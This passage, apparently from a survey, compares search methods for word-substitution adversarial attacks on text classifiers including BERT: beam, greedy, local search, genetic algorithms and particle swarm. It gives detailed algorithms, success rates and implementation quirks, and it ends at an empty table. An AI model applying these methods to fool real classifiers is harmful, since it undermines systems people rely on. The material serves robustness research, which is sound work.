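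In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through An Improved Beam Search Algorithm*, Zhao, Ge and colleagues (2021) tried to reduce the harm from bad early choices. Their attack on short texts goes through the words in a fixed order, and at each word it keeps the three best new texts along with all the texts it already had. A text that looks poor in one round can therefore still be used in a later one, and the attack can leave a word unchanged. The set grows by three texts per round, so the tenth round has 28 texts to extend.

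Zhao and colleagues compared their improved beam search with a genetic algorithm, a particle swarm and PWWS, giving all four the same synonyms. The improved search had the highest success rate, or tied for it, in 14 of 16 combinations of dataset and victim model. Against BERT on SST-2 it reached 91.6%, compared with 90.9% for the particle swarm and 79.9% for PWWS. Against BERT on IMDB it succeeded on every text with a quarter of the particle swarm's queries. The IMDB result is little evidence for the improvement itself, though, because on long texts they run an ordinary beam search first and use the improved one only where that fails.

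### When greedy search comes with a guarantee

Greedy search is provably good if the changes have diminishing returns. Write f(S) for the fall in the true label's probability that a set of changes S causes. The function f is submodular if, for any set S contained in a larger set T, and any change x outside T,

f(S ∪ {x}) − f(S) ≥ f(T ∪ {x}) − f(T).

This means that a change adds no more to a text after other changes have been made than it would have added before them. Dutta, Gharesifard and Smith (2026), in *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control*, illustrate the property with sensors that each cover a disc of ground. As more sensors are placed, a new disc overlaps more with the existing ones and covers less new ground.

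The guarantee also needs f to be monotone, meaning that an extra change never undoes any of the fall. The argument then runs as follows for an attack that may make k changes:

1. Take the best possible set of k changes, and call the difference between its fall and the fall achieved so far the gap.
2. Adding all k of those changes to the current text would close the gap.
3. Because returns diminish, the gains from adding them one at a time, each to the current text, sum to at least the gap. At least one of them must therefore close 1/k of it.
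4. Greedy search takes the best single change there is, so it closes at least 1/k of the gap in every round.

After k rounds, at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the original gap is left. This fraction is always less than 1/e, or about 37%, so greedy search achieves at least 63% of the best possible fall.

For two changes, the formula guarantees that greedy search achieves at least 75% of the largest possible fall in probability. In the worked case, it achieved a fall of 0.12 out of a possible 0.50, or 24%. The guarantee doesn't apply because the case isn't submodular. Making change b alone doesn't lower the probability, but making it after a lowers the probability by a further 0.48. If returns had diminished, a and b together could have lowered the probability by at most 0.02.

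For nearly submodular functions, greedy search has a weaker guarantee of reaching at least 1 − e^(−γ) of the optimum, where the submodularity ratio γ is the smallest possible value of the sum of separate gains divided by the joint gain. For a and b the ratio is 0.02/0.50, or 0.04, which lowers the guarantee to about 4%. Greedy search did better than that, but the theory doesn't explain why.

Diminishing returns would also speed up the search. Dutta and colleagues describe "lazy" greedy search, which stores each item's last known gain and rescores an item only when it reaches the top of the list. Under submodularity, a stored gain may be too high but never too low, so lazy search finds the same result as ordinary greedy search, often with far fewer evaluations. On text, it could fail in the same way as a fixed saliency ranking, because the stored gain of b is zero and lazy search would leave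 b at the bottom of the list even after taking a.

### How far the guarantee applies to text

Real attacks break the conditions in several ways. The 63% guarantee applies when the only limit is on the number of changes, but in a real attack each word can also take only one substitute at a time. This restriction is called a partition matroid, and it lowers the guarantee for greedy search to 50%, according to both Dutta and colleagues and *Greedy Maximization of Functions with Bounded Curvature under Partition Matroid Constraints* (2018). *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives 63% for this case too, which seems to be a mistake.

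Attacks are also not monotone, since a substitute can raise the probability of the true label. Dutta and colleagues construct a submodular but non-monotone example in which greedy search first takes the item with the largest immediate gain, gains nothing from adding any other, and ends with about 1/(n − 1) of the best value, where n is the number of items. On functions like this, a search that picks at random among the k best items in each round achieves at least 37% of the best value on average.

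Even where the guarantee holds, it doesn't ensure that the attack succeeds, because it only covers the size of the drop in probability. If the best set of changes lowers the probability of a text's original label from 0.90 to 0.40, 63% of that drop would leave it at about 0.58, and the label would not change.

The main positive result for text comes from Lei and colleagues, who proved in 2019 that the attacker's objective is submodular for simplified versions of some popular convolutional and recurrent text classifiers. Greedy attacks on these simplified classifiers therefore reach 63% of the optimum. According to Yoo and colleagues, no other text attack has used submodularity. The proof doesn't cover BERT or other transformers. Yoo and colleagues suspect from their own experiments that attacks on transformers may be approximately submodular, but they leave the question for later work.

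Liu and colleagues tested whether the objective was submodular for 100 texts from each of three datasets. The victim models were a convolutional network for AG's News, a bidirectional LSTM for SST-2 and BERT for IMDB. The objective was submodular for only one of the 300 texts, which came from SST-2. It was therefore not submodular for any text given to the convolutional network, the kind of model that Lei and colleagues had simplified for their proof.

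The test is strict because a single violation of any size fails it. In the example Liu and colleagues give, a second substitute adds 0.00000477 to the target label's probability when it should have added at most 0.00000292. An attacker could safely ignore a violation that small. The count shows that exact submodularity is rare in practice, but not whether real texts contain many pairs like a and b.

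### Local search

Liu and colleagues' own method allows an attack to change its mind. In each round it considers three kinds of move:

- insertion, which puts a substitute in place of an original word;
- deletion, which brings an original word back;
- exchange, which swaps one substitute for another.

Suppose the attack has changed "I love this movie" to "I like this movie". It can now insert another substitution ("film" for "movie"), undo one by restoring "love", or exchange "like" for a different substitute, such as "favor". It scores all such moves, makes the best one, and stops when none improves the score. If it could only insert substitutions, this would be greedy search.

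In the worked case, local search could make the attack succeed by exchanging c for b, which turns a and c into a and b. The algorithm as written permits this exchange between two different words, but the paper's example and its count of queries per round fit only exchanges within one word, which would leave the search stuck at 0.78.

Liu and colleagues proved a bound for any text that none of the three moves can improve. Here f is the probability of a wrong label, not the fall. If f is submodular and at least one word has more than two substitutes, local search reaches at least half of the best possible value. If no word has that many, the guaranteed share is one third. Half is not enough to guarantee a successful attack on a two-class model, because the best possible value is at most 1, and half of that is at most 0.5, the point where the label might change.

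A weaker form of the bound holds even when f is not submodular. It subtracts a penalty equal to the largest amount by which any pair of changes outperforms the sum of its parts, multiplied by a factor that grows with the number of available substitutes. For a text with 60 substitutes, where local search selects three and the best solution uses three others, that factor is 168. Even if the largest amount is only 0.01, the penalty is 1.68, which makes the bound negative and therefore uninformative. For one randomly chosen SST-2 sentence, Liu and colleagues found that the bound against BERT was close to 0.5 and that local search got near the true optimum. They had to query every possible text to establish this, so an attacker couldn't use the bound to predict which attacks will work.

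The experiments support the method better than the theory does. Liu and colleagues replaced the search algorithm in several published attacks with local search and kept everything else the same. They used texts of 10 to 100 words and counted an attack as failed if it changed more than 25% of the words. Both population methods used 60 candidate texts and ran for up to 20 rounds, and their figures are averages over ten runs. Each table cell shows the success rate and the average number of queries.

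| Dataset and victim | Population method | Local search | Greedy search |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, two-way LSTM | swarm: 99.8%, 3,613 | 99.9%, 2,220 | 99.8%, 2,103 |
| IMDB, BERT | swarm: 94.8%, 5,375 | 94.2%, 4,332 | 91.2%, 3,967 |
| SST-2, two-way LSTM | swarm: 93.7%, 1,269 | 94.1%, 295 | 93.6%, 257 |
| SST-2, BERT | swarm: 89.4%, 1,642 | 89.6%, 344 | 88.7%, 266 |
| SNLI, two-way LSTM | swarm: 72.8%, 2,931 | 74.7%, 246 | 74.5%, 173 |
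| SNLI, BERT | swarm: 76.4%, 2,151 | 76.4%, 233 | 75.8%, 174 |
| IMDB, LSTM | genetic: 94.6%, 2,257 | 99.3%, 665 | not tested |
| SNLI, simple network | genetic: 33.8%, 2,989 | 42.8%, 128 | not tested |

Local search matched the particle swarm's success rate and clearly beat the genetic algorithm's, with fewer queries in every row. The saving was about ninefold or more in the three SNLI rows, three- to fivefold in three others, and only 20% to 40% over the particle swarm on IMDB. Liu and colleagues somewhat overstate it when they describe it as an order of magnitude in six of the eight rows. The advantage shrinks on long texts because each round of local search scores every position.

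Local search succeeded more often than attacks that rank the words first, but it used more queries. On one-sentence film reviews, replacing TextFooler's ranking with local search raised the success rate against BERT from 78.6% to 92.9% and the number of queries from 128 to 614.

Plain greedy search came within one point of local search in five of six comparisons by Liu and colleagues, and used 5% to 30% fewer queries. The exception was BERT on IMDB, where deletion and exchange added three points. So most of the advantage over the particle swarm comes from scoring every single change and taking the best, and very little comes from being able to undo a change.

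## Genetic algorithms

A genetic algorithm chooses changes at random and improves a population of altered texts together, whereas greedy search and local search use most of their queries to check every possible next change. Each text has a fitness, which measures how close it is to fooling the victim model. Fitter texts are more likely to become parents. Crossover mixes the words of two parents into a child, and mutation then changes the child slightly. Each new population is called a generation.

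### The algorithm of Alzantot and colleagues

Most later genetic algorithms for adversarial text build on the one Alzantot and colleagues published in 2018. The attacker chooses a target label, such as "positive" for a negative review, and a text's fitness is the probability the victim model assigns to that label.

All new substitutes come from a routine called Perturb, which changes one word:

1. It draws a word at random, with a probability proportional to the number of neighbours the word has within a distance δ = 0.5 in the counter-fitted embeddings. It never draws common articles and prepositions.
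2. It takes the word's N = 8 nearest neighbours and discards any that lie further away than δ.
3. It uses a language model to score how well each remaining neighbour fits the surrounding words, and keeps the best K = 4.
4. It queries the victim model with each of these in place, and keeps the one that gives the target label the highest probability.

If the replaceable words of a sentence have 8, 6, 4 and 2 neighbours, Perturb draws the first word 40% of the time and the last word 10%. Unlike a saliency ranking, this takes no queries. But the draw does not depend on the victim model, so a word with many synonyms comes up often even if it has little effect on the model's output.

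The whole attack then runs as follows:

1. It applies Perturb to the original 60 times, which gives 60 texts with one change each.
2. It measures the fitness of every text. If the fittest one now has the target label, the attack returns it and stops.
3. Otherwise it copies the fittest text, unaltered, into the next generation.
4. It fills the other 59 places with children. For each child it draws two parents with probabilities proportional to their fitness, takes each word from one parent or the other with equal probability, and applies Perturb to the result.
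5. It returns to step 2, for at most 20 generations.

### One generation worked through

Suppose a population has four texts, with fitness 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. These add up to 1, so they are the probabilities of being drawn. The best text is the first parent 40% of the time, and at least one of the two parents 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). The two parents are the same text with probability 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.30, and the child is then a copy of that text with one further mutation.

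If the parents instead each have one change, at different positions, the child inherits each change with probability 1/2. It therefore gets both with probability 1/4, exactly one with probability 1/2, and neither with probability 1/4. In the last case, crossover has restored the original text, and Perturb starts again from there. Because step 3 copies the best text, such losses can never lower the highest fitness in the population.

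Drawing parents at random also preserves some changes that look unpromising. In the earlier example, greedy search chose change c and missed the pair of a and b. In a genetic algorithm, a text with only change b has a fitness of 0.10, and a text with only change c has a fitness of 0.20. The text with b is half as likely to become a parent, but b can still be combined with a.

TextAttack's version selects parents slightly differently. It passes the fitness values through a softmax with a temperature of 0.3, which makes each text's chance of selection proportional to e^(fitness/0.3). With the four values above, the best text's chance falls only from 40% to 38%. But if the victim model is very confident and the values are 0.001, 0.002, 0.003 and 0.004, the best text still has a 40% chance under the original rule, while the softmax gives all four texts a chance of about 25%. Early in an attack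 on a confident model, TextAttack therefore selects parents almost uniformly at random.

### Results on reviews and sentence pairs

Alzantot and colleagues attacked 1,000 IMDB reviews, limited to 100 words each, and 500 SNLI sentence pairs, all of which the victim models had classified correctly. The IMDB victim was an LSTM with 90% accuracy, and the attack could change up to 20% of the words. The SNLI victim was a simpler network with 83% accuracy, and the attack could change up to 25% of the words in the second sentence. The SNLI attack succeeded only if it changed "entailment" to "contradiction" or the reverse, so a change to the third label, "neutral", did not count.

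The attack succeeded on 97% of the reviews and changed 14.7% of their words on average. On SNLI, it succeeded on 70% of the examples and changed 23% of the words on average. The second sentences in SNLI average only nine words, so the limit usually allows two changes. Sometimes one was enough, as when replacing "runner" with "racer" in "A runner wants to head for the finish line" switched the model's prediction from entailment (86% confidence) to contradiction (43%).

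To test whether the population helps, the researchers also applied Perturb repeatedly to a single text. This succeeded on only 52% of the reviews and changed 19% of the words. It never succeeded on SNLI within the limit. The population beats a single random chain of changes, but it also gets far more attempts. A full run calls Perturb up to 1,240 times, while the single text reaches its limit of 20 changes after somewhat more than 20 calls. The comparison doesn't show whether a population is better than ranking the words, because the baseline doesn't rank them.

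On one TitanX graphics card, successful attacks took an average of 43.5 seconds for a review and 5 seconds for a sentence pair. Alzantot and colleagues call these times reasonable, which is true for a single text. At that speed, the 1,000 adversarial reviews they later generated for a training experiment would have taken about 12 hours.

Twenty volunteers then labelled 100 of the altered reviews, and 92.3% of their answers matched the original label. Alzantot and colleagues give no figure for unaltered reviews, so it is hard to tell how many of the errors came from the changes. The volunteers also rated how much the altered reviews differed from the originals, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different), and the average was 2.23. The researchers describe this as a small difference, although it is not far below the scale's midpoint of 2.5.

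### A faster version with fixed substitutes

The original attack looks up neighbours and runs the language model on the text as it stands, so it has to repeat this work for every child. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, drew up the list of substitutes for each position once, from the original text. They also switched to a faster language model, which could take in six words on either side of the substitute instead of one. A substitute w̃ at position i stays on the list if

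log P(surrounding words with w̃) ≥ log P(surrounding words with the original word) − 5.

With natural logarithms, this allows a substitute to make the passage up to about 150 times less likely.

Fixed lists also stop the meaning from drifting. If the attack can swap a replacement for one of its own neighbours, it can eventually reach a word with quite a different meaning. Jia and colleagues found that chains of neighbours connect 19,122 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary, including "good", "excellent", "bad" and "terrible".

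With a population of 60 and up to 40 rounds, this version took a little over three hours to attack 1,000 IMDB reviews, or about 11 seconds each. That is a quarter of the original time per review, even though some reviews were hundreds of words long and most attacks failed, which meant running all 40 rounds. The hardware may explain some of the difference. TextAttack includes a warning that the language model in the original attack is very slow, and a recommendation to use the faster version.

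The same experiments provide a rare check on how much a genetic search misses. Jia and colleagues trained their classifiers so that, for many texts, they could prove that no permitted combination of substitutes changes the label. Their convolutional network kept the right label on 75.0% of the reviews after the genetic attack, and provably kept it under every permitted combination on 74.2%. The attack therefore missed successful substitutions for at most 0.8% of the reviews, or eight out of 1,000. For their two other robustly trained networks, it missed them for at most 1.7%.

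These cases were fairly easy to search, because the attack on the robust network either succeeded with a couple of changes or failed entirely. The attack cut the accuracy of normally trained networks to between 7% and 10%, but the proof covers less than 1% of reviews for those networks, so we can learn almost nothing from it about what the search missed.

### A different start and a different crossover

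*Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2019) presents the improved genetic algorithm, which changes three parts of the algorithm.

The first population has one text for each word of the input, with that word replaced by its most damaging synonym, so no word is left out by chance. Building this population takes the same tests as the first round of greedy search, but the genetic algorithm keeps the best text for each position rather than only the best one overall.

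Crossover cuts both parents at one random point and joins the first part of one to the second part of the other. Whether a child inherits two changes now depends on how far apart they are. Suppose that in a 20-word text, one parent has a change at word 5 and the other has a change at word 15. The child gets both if its first part comes from the first parent and the cut falls between the two words, which has a probability of 1/2 × 10/20 = 1/4, as before. If the changes are at words 5 and 6, the probability drops to 1/2 × 1/20 = 1/40. But neighbouring changes already in the same parent nearly always stay together.

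The third difference is that the attack may replace a word it has already replaced. Wang and colleagues introduced this to help the attack escape local optima, and they say the original algorithm didn't allow it. Jia and colleagues say the original did allow it, and they removed it because it caused the meaning to drift. The description by Alzantot and colleagues has no rule against it. TextAttack's version of the improved algorithm allows at most five replacements per position.

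On Yahoo! Answers, the improved algorithm lowered accuracy more than the original did for all three victim models. The convolutional network fell to 8.9% instead of 13.7%, the LSTM to 10.5% instead of 15.8%, and the bidirectional LSTM to 12.4% instead of 13.0%. PWWS lowered the convolutional network's accuracy to 10.3%, which is between the results of the two genetic algorithms.

The improved version also changed fewer words in seven of nine combinations of dataset and victim model. On IMDB, for example, it changed 5.3% of the words to fool the LSTM, compared with 10.0% for the original. Both exceptions were on AG's News.

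Wang and colleagues asked 35 volunteers to classify 700 IMDB reviews. The volunteers classified 93.7% of the unaltered reviews correctly, and were slightly more accurate on texts from the improved algorithm than on texts from the original algorithm. The 93.7% figure suggests that the 92.3% in the earlier study may be close to the best people can do.

### Rewarding smaller changes

The original fitness score does not reward a text for staying close to its source. On average, a child inherits half of its parents' combined changes, and Perturb may then add another, so the texts tend to move further from the source with every generation. The attack keeps the number of changes down only by stopping at the first success and rejecting texts that exceed the limit.

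Some researchers still use genetic search because they want few changes. In *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods*, Burger and Walter (2025) adapted the algorithm to attack LIME, which explains a classifier's decision by listing the words that mattered most. They wanted to find the fewest replacements that would substantially alter the explanation without changing the predicted label, and they considered the greedy searches of earlier work poorly suited to this.

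A genetic algorithm can also include closeness to the original text in its score. Mathai, Khare and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Black-Box Attacks On Text Classifiers Using Multi-Objective Genetic Optimization*, rated each text on how far it moved the classifier's output, how many words it left in place, and how similar its meaning was to the original's. One text beats another if it is at least as good on all three measures. When the attack could add typing errors as well as substitute words, it succeeded on 66% of short reviews and 36% of IMDB reviews, averaged over three classifiers. Each round took 0.5 seconds with substitutes from embeddings, or 3 seconds with a neural network that rewrites the sentence, so the maximum of 60 rounds could take 30 seconds to 3 minutes per text.

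Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization*, got much better results with an attack called HydraText. It has no crossover, so it is an evolutionary algorithm in a looser sense. It scores a text on two main objectives:

- the probability of a wrong label, which counts as 1 as soon as the text fools the model;
- the number of changed words, where fewer is better.

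A text stays in the population only if no other text is better on one of the two main objectives and at least as good on the other. If two texts tie on both, the one closer in meaning to the original stays. The population therefore contains at most one text for each number of changes.

HydraText starts from the original text. In each round it picks one text from the population at random and makes three new ones, using the insertion, deletion and exchange moves of local search. Suppose the population holds texts with zero, one, two and three changes, and only the last fools the model. If a new text fools the model with two changes, it is at least as good as the old two-change text and better than the three-change one, so it replaces both. After its first success, the search keeps looking for a text that fools the model with fewer changes. It stops when it has tried every neighbour of its best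 text or reached 2,000 rounds, which is at most 6,000 queries.

Liu and colleagues attacked every test text that the victim had classified correctly, up to 5,000 per victim, with the same limits on text length and changed words as in their local search experiments. The table gives the success rate, the share of words changed and the average number of queries against BERT.

| Dataset | Genetic algorithm of 2018 | PWWS | TextFooler | HydraText |
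|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 77.7%, 10.4%, 3,032 | 62.4%, 6.8%, 123 | 99.3%, 5.8%, 221 | 100%, 3.7%, 1,324 |
| MR | 57.3%, 11.3%, 795 | 44.5%, 11.2%, 36 | 78.6%, 14.7%, 128 | 86.1%, 10.8%, 272 |
| AG's News | 34.8%, 12.8%, 4,326 | 47.0%, 15.3%, 72 | 57.5%, 12.9%, 338 | 75.0%, 11.7%, 1,357 |
| SNLI | 59.8%, 11.2%, 196 | 54.6%, 11.1%, 17 | 88.9%, 11.1%, 69 | 92.2%, 10.3%, 125 |

HydraText succeeded most often and changed the fewest words in all four rows, but it needed two to six times as many queries as TextFooler. The original genetic algorithm had a lower success rate than TextFooler in every row and needed about 3 to 14 times as many queries. Even against an LSTM on IMDB, it succeeded only 82% of the time, compared with the 97% that Alzantot and colleagues had reported against their own LSTM.

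However, HydraText took its substitutes from HowNet, which offers far more of them than the embeddings the genetic algorithm used. The table therefore can't show how much of the gap is due to the search.

Five volunteers judged texts that HydraText had generated from MR reviews, and by majority vote 78% of the texts kept their original label. The other 22% counted as successful attacks but were not valid adversarial examples, even though HydraText tries to keep its changes small. HydraText can run on predicted labels alone, as can a genetic algorithm by Maheshwary and colleagues.

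### GAversary

GAversary, a genetic algorithm that Singh and colleagues published in 2026, picks the word to replace with equal probability from all words except stop words. It chooses candidates by context instead of by meaning. It hides the word, uses up to four words on either side to estimate which embedding vector belongs in the gap, and takes the words closest to that vector. From these it keeps the one that moves the model furthest towards a wrong label. Each text in the first population already has up to five changes, and the algorithm does not constrain similarity or part of speech.

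Singh and colleagues compared it with two other attacks, BAE and A2T. BAE fills gaps with suggestions from BERT. A2T takes its substitutes from counter-fitted embeddings and ranks the words by the victim's gradients, so it isn't strictly a black-box attack. The table gives the victim's accuracy after each attack and, in brackets, the share of words changed.

| Dataset and victim | No attack | BAE | A2T | GAversary |
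|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR, word CNN | 76.8% | 27.6% (12.9%) | 44.3% (13.7%) | 5.8% (21.4%) |
| MR, LSTM | 77.9% | 25.0% (11.8%) | 38.6% (11.4%) | 7.0% (20.4%) |
| MR, BERT | 84.2% | 36.5% (13.7%) | 59.8% (12.0%) | 19.5% (20.7%) |
| AG's News, word CNN | 91.6% | 73.9% (6.7%) | 82.2% (8.5%) | 56.9% (13.1%) |
| AG's News, LSTM | 91.6% | 73.5% (6.7%) | 77.5% (7.6%) | 62.1% (12.7%) |
| AG's News, BERT | 95.1% | 81.6% (7.3%) | 82.9% (7.7%) | 73.2% (12.3%) |

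GAversary lowered accuracy the most in every row, but it changed 1.5 to 2 times as many words as the other attacks. An attack without constraints should succeed more often whatever its search method, so these results are weak evidence for genetic search itself. Some replacements were close in meaning, such as "crying" for "tears". Others made no sense, such as "per" for "the", even though the attack is supposed to leave stop words like "the" unchanged.

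Only one of Singh and colleagues' comparisons supports their summary that GAversary takes about 5% longer to run. On a subset of MR with BERT as the victim, GAversary took 1,547 seconds, 4% longer than BAE (1,484) and nearly four times as long as A2T (400). Against the convolutional network, GAversary was the fastest at 66 seconds, compared with 117 for A2T and 666 for BAE. BAE was probably slower there because it has to run BERT to find substitutes, while GAversary only compares word vectors. That advantage disappears when the victim is itself a large model and each query is slow.

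The query counts are harder to interpret. Singh and colleagues report that GAversary averages 92 queries per text against the convolutional network on MR, compared with 59 for BAE and 16 for A2T. They give the population as 60 in the method description but 20 in the list of settings. Even with a population of 20 and five mutations per member, GAversary makes 100 mutations before the first generation, and each should involve querying the model with several candidates. An average of 92 seems too low to include all of those queries unless many attacks end during this first stage.

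## Particle swarm optimization

The particle swarm attack of Zang and colleagues started out as a genetic algorithm. Zang, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Open the Boxes of Words*, an early draft of the same paper, took the algorithm of Alzantot and colleagues and gave it substitutes from HowNet and a new fitness score:

f = (c − c_orig) / m.

Here c is the probability of the target label for the altered text, c_orig is the same probability for the original, and m is the share of words changed. Raising the probability from 0.10 to 0.40 by changing 5% of the words gives a score of 6, while raising it from 0.10 to 0.60 by changing 20% gives 2.5. The final version, published in 2020, keeps HowNet but replaces the genetic algorithm with particle swarm optimization.

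### The classical swarm

Eberhart and Kennedy introduced particle swarm optimization in 1995. It searches a continuous space with a group of moving points, called particles. Each particle has a position x and a velocity v, and keeps a record of the best position it has visited, p. The whole swarm shares a record of the best position any particle has visited, g. In every iteration, each coordinate of each particle changes as follows:

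- v ← ω·v + c₁·r₁·(p − x) + c₂·r₂·(g − x);
- x ← x + v.

The inertia weight ω determines how much of the old velocity carries over. The constants c₁ and c₂ set the strength of the two pulls, and r₁ and r₂ are random numbers.

Suppose a particle is at 2 with a velocity of 0.5, its own best position is 4, and the swarm's best is 7. The pull towards each best position grows with the particle's distance from it. With ω = 0.8 and c·r = 0.5 for both pulls, the new velocity is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.5 × (4 − 2) + 0.5 × (7 − 2) = 3.9, and the particle moves to 5.9.

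### The version for text

Words can't be added or subtracted like numbers, so Zang and colleagues redefined the velocity and position updates. A position is a whole text, and each word is one coordinate. The score of a position is the probability that the victim model gives the target label. The attack makes 60 copies of the original text, changes one word in each, gives them random velocities, and runs for up to 20 iterations. It stops as soon as any text fools the model.

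Each word d of a particle has its own velocity, which changes according to

v_d ← ω·v_d + (1 − ω)·[I(p_d, x_d) + I(g_d, x_d)],

where I is 1 if the two words are the same and −1 if they differ. The inertia weight falls during the run. In iteration t of T it is

ω = (ω_max − ω_min)·(T − t)/T + ω_min,

with ω_max = 0.8 and ω_min = 0.2. Early on, a word's velocity therefore depends mostly on its previous value, and towards the end mostly on the latest comparison with the two best texts.

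The particle then has two chances to move. With probability P_i it moves towards its own best text, and with probability P_g it moves towards the swarm's best. P_i falls from 0.8 to 0.2 over the run while P_g rises from 0.2 to 0.8, so the particles first explore around their own best texts and later gather around the swarm's best. When a particle moves, it copies each word from the best text with probability sigmoid(v_d) = 1/(1 + e^(−v_d)), which is one half at a velocity of 0 and rises with velocity.

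Copying can only spread changes that some particle already has, so the attack also needs mutation to find new ones. After the moves, each particle mutates with a probability of 1 minus twice the share of its words that differ from the original. A text with 10% of its words changed has an 80% chance of mutating, and one with half its words changed never mutates.

In TextAttack's reimplementation, a mutation finds the best substitute at every position, then picks one position at random with probability proportional to the improvement in score. If the best substitutes at three positions raise the score by 0.10, 0.05 and 0, the probabilities of picking those positions are 2/3, 1/3 and 0.

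### Disagreement lowers the chance of moving

If a word has a velocity of 0.5 in the first iteration, when the inertia weight is 0.8, its old velocity contributes 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 to its new velocity.

If the word matches one of the two best texts but not the other, the comparisons cancel out, so the velocity is 0.4 and the chance of copying is sigmoid(0.4), or about 0.60. If the word differs from both, the comparisons contribute 0.2 × (−2) = −0.4, so the velocity drops to 0 and the chance of copying to 0.50. If it matches both, the chance rises to 0.69, but copying would not change the word.

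In classical particle swarm optimization, the pull toward the best positions grows with a particle's distance from them. In the text version, the pull is weaker where the particle's text differs from the best texts, and it weakens further with time. If a word keeps differing from both best texts, the chance of replacing it with a word from one of them falls from 0.50 to 0.39 in the second iteration and 0.30 in the third.

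TextAttack reverses the signs of I, which might suggest that the original signs are a misprint, but it also reverses the direction of copying. Its function returns −3 for matching words and +3 for different ones. Its calls to the copying routine, which a GitHub user quoted when asking whether the inputs were in the right order, start from the best text and copy the particle's own words into it. A higher velocity therefore makes the particle more likely to keep its own word.

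The two reversals cancel out, and the larger numbers make the effect stronger:

| The particle's word | Chance of taking the best text's word, as published | The same chance in TextAttack |
|---|---|---|
| matches one best text, differs from the other | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| differs from both | 0.50 | 0.17 |

If only the signs were reversed, a word that differed from both would be replaced by the best text's word with probability 0.83, much as one would expect of a swarm. The order of the inputs in TextAttack looks like a mistake. According to a comment in the code, the particle should stay where it is if a move keeps breaking the constraints, but with the inputs in this order the routine returns the best text instead.

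The velocities probably don't explain why the attack works. If every velocity were zero, a moving particle would take each word from itself or from a best text with equal probability, which is exactly how the genetic algorithm of Alzantot and colleagues mixes two parents. The attack would still differ in that one of the two texts being mixed is always a best text, and that the mutation in TextAttack searches much harder for a good change. Zang and colleagues don't report a test with the velocities switched off, which would show how much they contribute.

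TextAttack also includes a later variant called LEAP, which changes most of these parts. It adjusts the inertia weight for each particle separately and always mutates to the best neighbouring text instead of drawing one at random. It passes the velocities through a softmax, so the probabilities for a whole text add up to 1 and a move changes the source of about one word on average. In the ordinary swarm, with probabilities near one half, a move would change the source of about ten words in a 20-word text, although many of those words would be the same in both texts.

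### Three sources of substitutes, three searches

Zang and colleagues combined three sources of substitutes with three search algorithms to vary one while holding the other fixed. The substitutes came from embeddings filtered by a language model, from WordNet or from HowNet. The search algorithms were the swarm, the genetic algorithm and PWWS's saliency-based ranking, which they call greedy. They ran all nine combinations against a bidirectional LSTM and BERT on IMDB, SST-2 and SNLI. The original texts had 10 to 100 words, and the 25% limit on changed words applied to every attack.

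Two rows of results in the paper's December 2020 copy can't both be right. Particle swarm optimization with embeddings and the genetic algorithm with HowNet have the same success rate to two decimal places in all six columns, although the texts they produced differ in quality. The catalogue record lists one typo corrected since the conference version but gives no details.

The second of those rows is more likely to be wrong. If it were right, the genetic algorithm would have done worse with HowNet than with WordNet in three of the six columns, despite having about four times as many substitutes. The other two searches did better with HowNet in every column. In the 2019 draft, the sememe-based genetic attack also beat the thesaurus-based one in seven of eight tests and tied in the other, though its new fitness score may have helped.

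The table leaves out both rows and gives the success rates for the other seven combinations.

| Substitutes | Search | LSTM, IMDB | LSTM, SST-2 | LSTM, SNLI | BERT, IMDB | BERT, SST-2 | BERT, SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | Genetic | 86.9% | 67.7% | 44.4% | 87.5% | 66.2% | 44.3% |
| Embeddings | Ranking | 80.9% | 69.0% | 47.7% | 62.5% | 56.2% | 42.4% |
| WordNet | Genetic | 95.5% | 73.0% | 51.4% | 92.9% | 78.4% | 56.0% |
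| WordNet | Ranking | 87.2% | 73.3% | 57.7% | 73.0% | 64.6% | 52.7% |
| WordNet | Swarm | 98.7% | 79.2% | 61.8% | 96.2% | 80.9% | 62.6% |
| HowNet | Ranking | 95.2% | 87.7% | 70.4% | 80.5% | 74.8% | 66.3% |
| HowNet | Swarm | 100% | 93.8% | 73.4% | 98.7% | 91.2% | 78.9% |

The WordNet rows give the most direct comparison of the searches because all three use the same synonyms. In every column, the swarm changed fewer words than the genetic algorithm and succeeded more often, by 2.5 to 10.4 percentage points. It also succeeded more often than the ranking, by 4 to 23 points, but changed slightly more words in five of the six columns, perhaps because it succeeded on harder texts where the ranking failed.

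On short texts, the source of the substitute words mattered more than the search algorithm. Replacing WordNet with HowNet raised the swarm's success rate on SST-2 and SNLI by 10 to 16 percentage points, while replacing the genetic algorithm with the swarm, using WordNet for both, raised the success rate by 2.5 to 10 points. On IMDB, HowNet could add only one to three points because the swarm already succeeded on over 96% of the texts with WordNet.

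Beating a ranking fixed in advance is also a fairly weak test, since plain greedy search did about as well as the swarm in most of Liu and colleagues' tests.

Texts generated to fool one model often didn't fool the other, so attacking several models may need a separate search for each. BERT correctly labeled 76% of the IMDB texts that the swarm had generated against the LSTM, 65% of the SST-2 texts and 60% of the SNLI texts. The swarm's texts transferred better than those of the two earlier attacks, the genetic algorithm with embeddings and PWWS, in five of six cases, but the advantage over PWWS on IMDB and SST-2 was at most about three points.

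### Whether the texts kept their labels

Many of the swarm's changes look harmless. Replacing "lack" with "dearth" in a complaint about a film's "utter lack of tension" caused the LSTM or BERT to classify it as positive, and replacing "dog" with "canine" caused a model to misclassify an SNLI example. To measure how often the altered texts kept their true label, Zang and colleagues sampled 200 successful SST-2 texts per attack and asked three Mechanical Turk workers to label each one as positive or negative. They counted a text as valid if the majority chose the original label.

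They compared the full swarm attack with the two earlier ones. They also loosened the genetic attack to see what would get worse if its success rate rose. The looser version considered 20 neighbours of a word instead of 8, allowed twice the distance, and kept 10 neighbours instead of 4. The last figure in each cell of the table is the product of the other two, an estimate of how often an attack produces a text that fools the model and keeps its true label.

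| Attack on SST-2 | LSTM: success, valid, both | BERT: success, valid, both |
|---|---|---|
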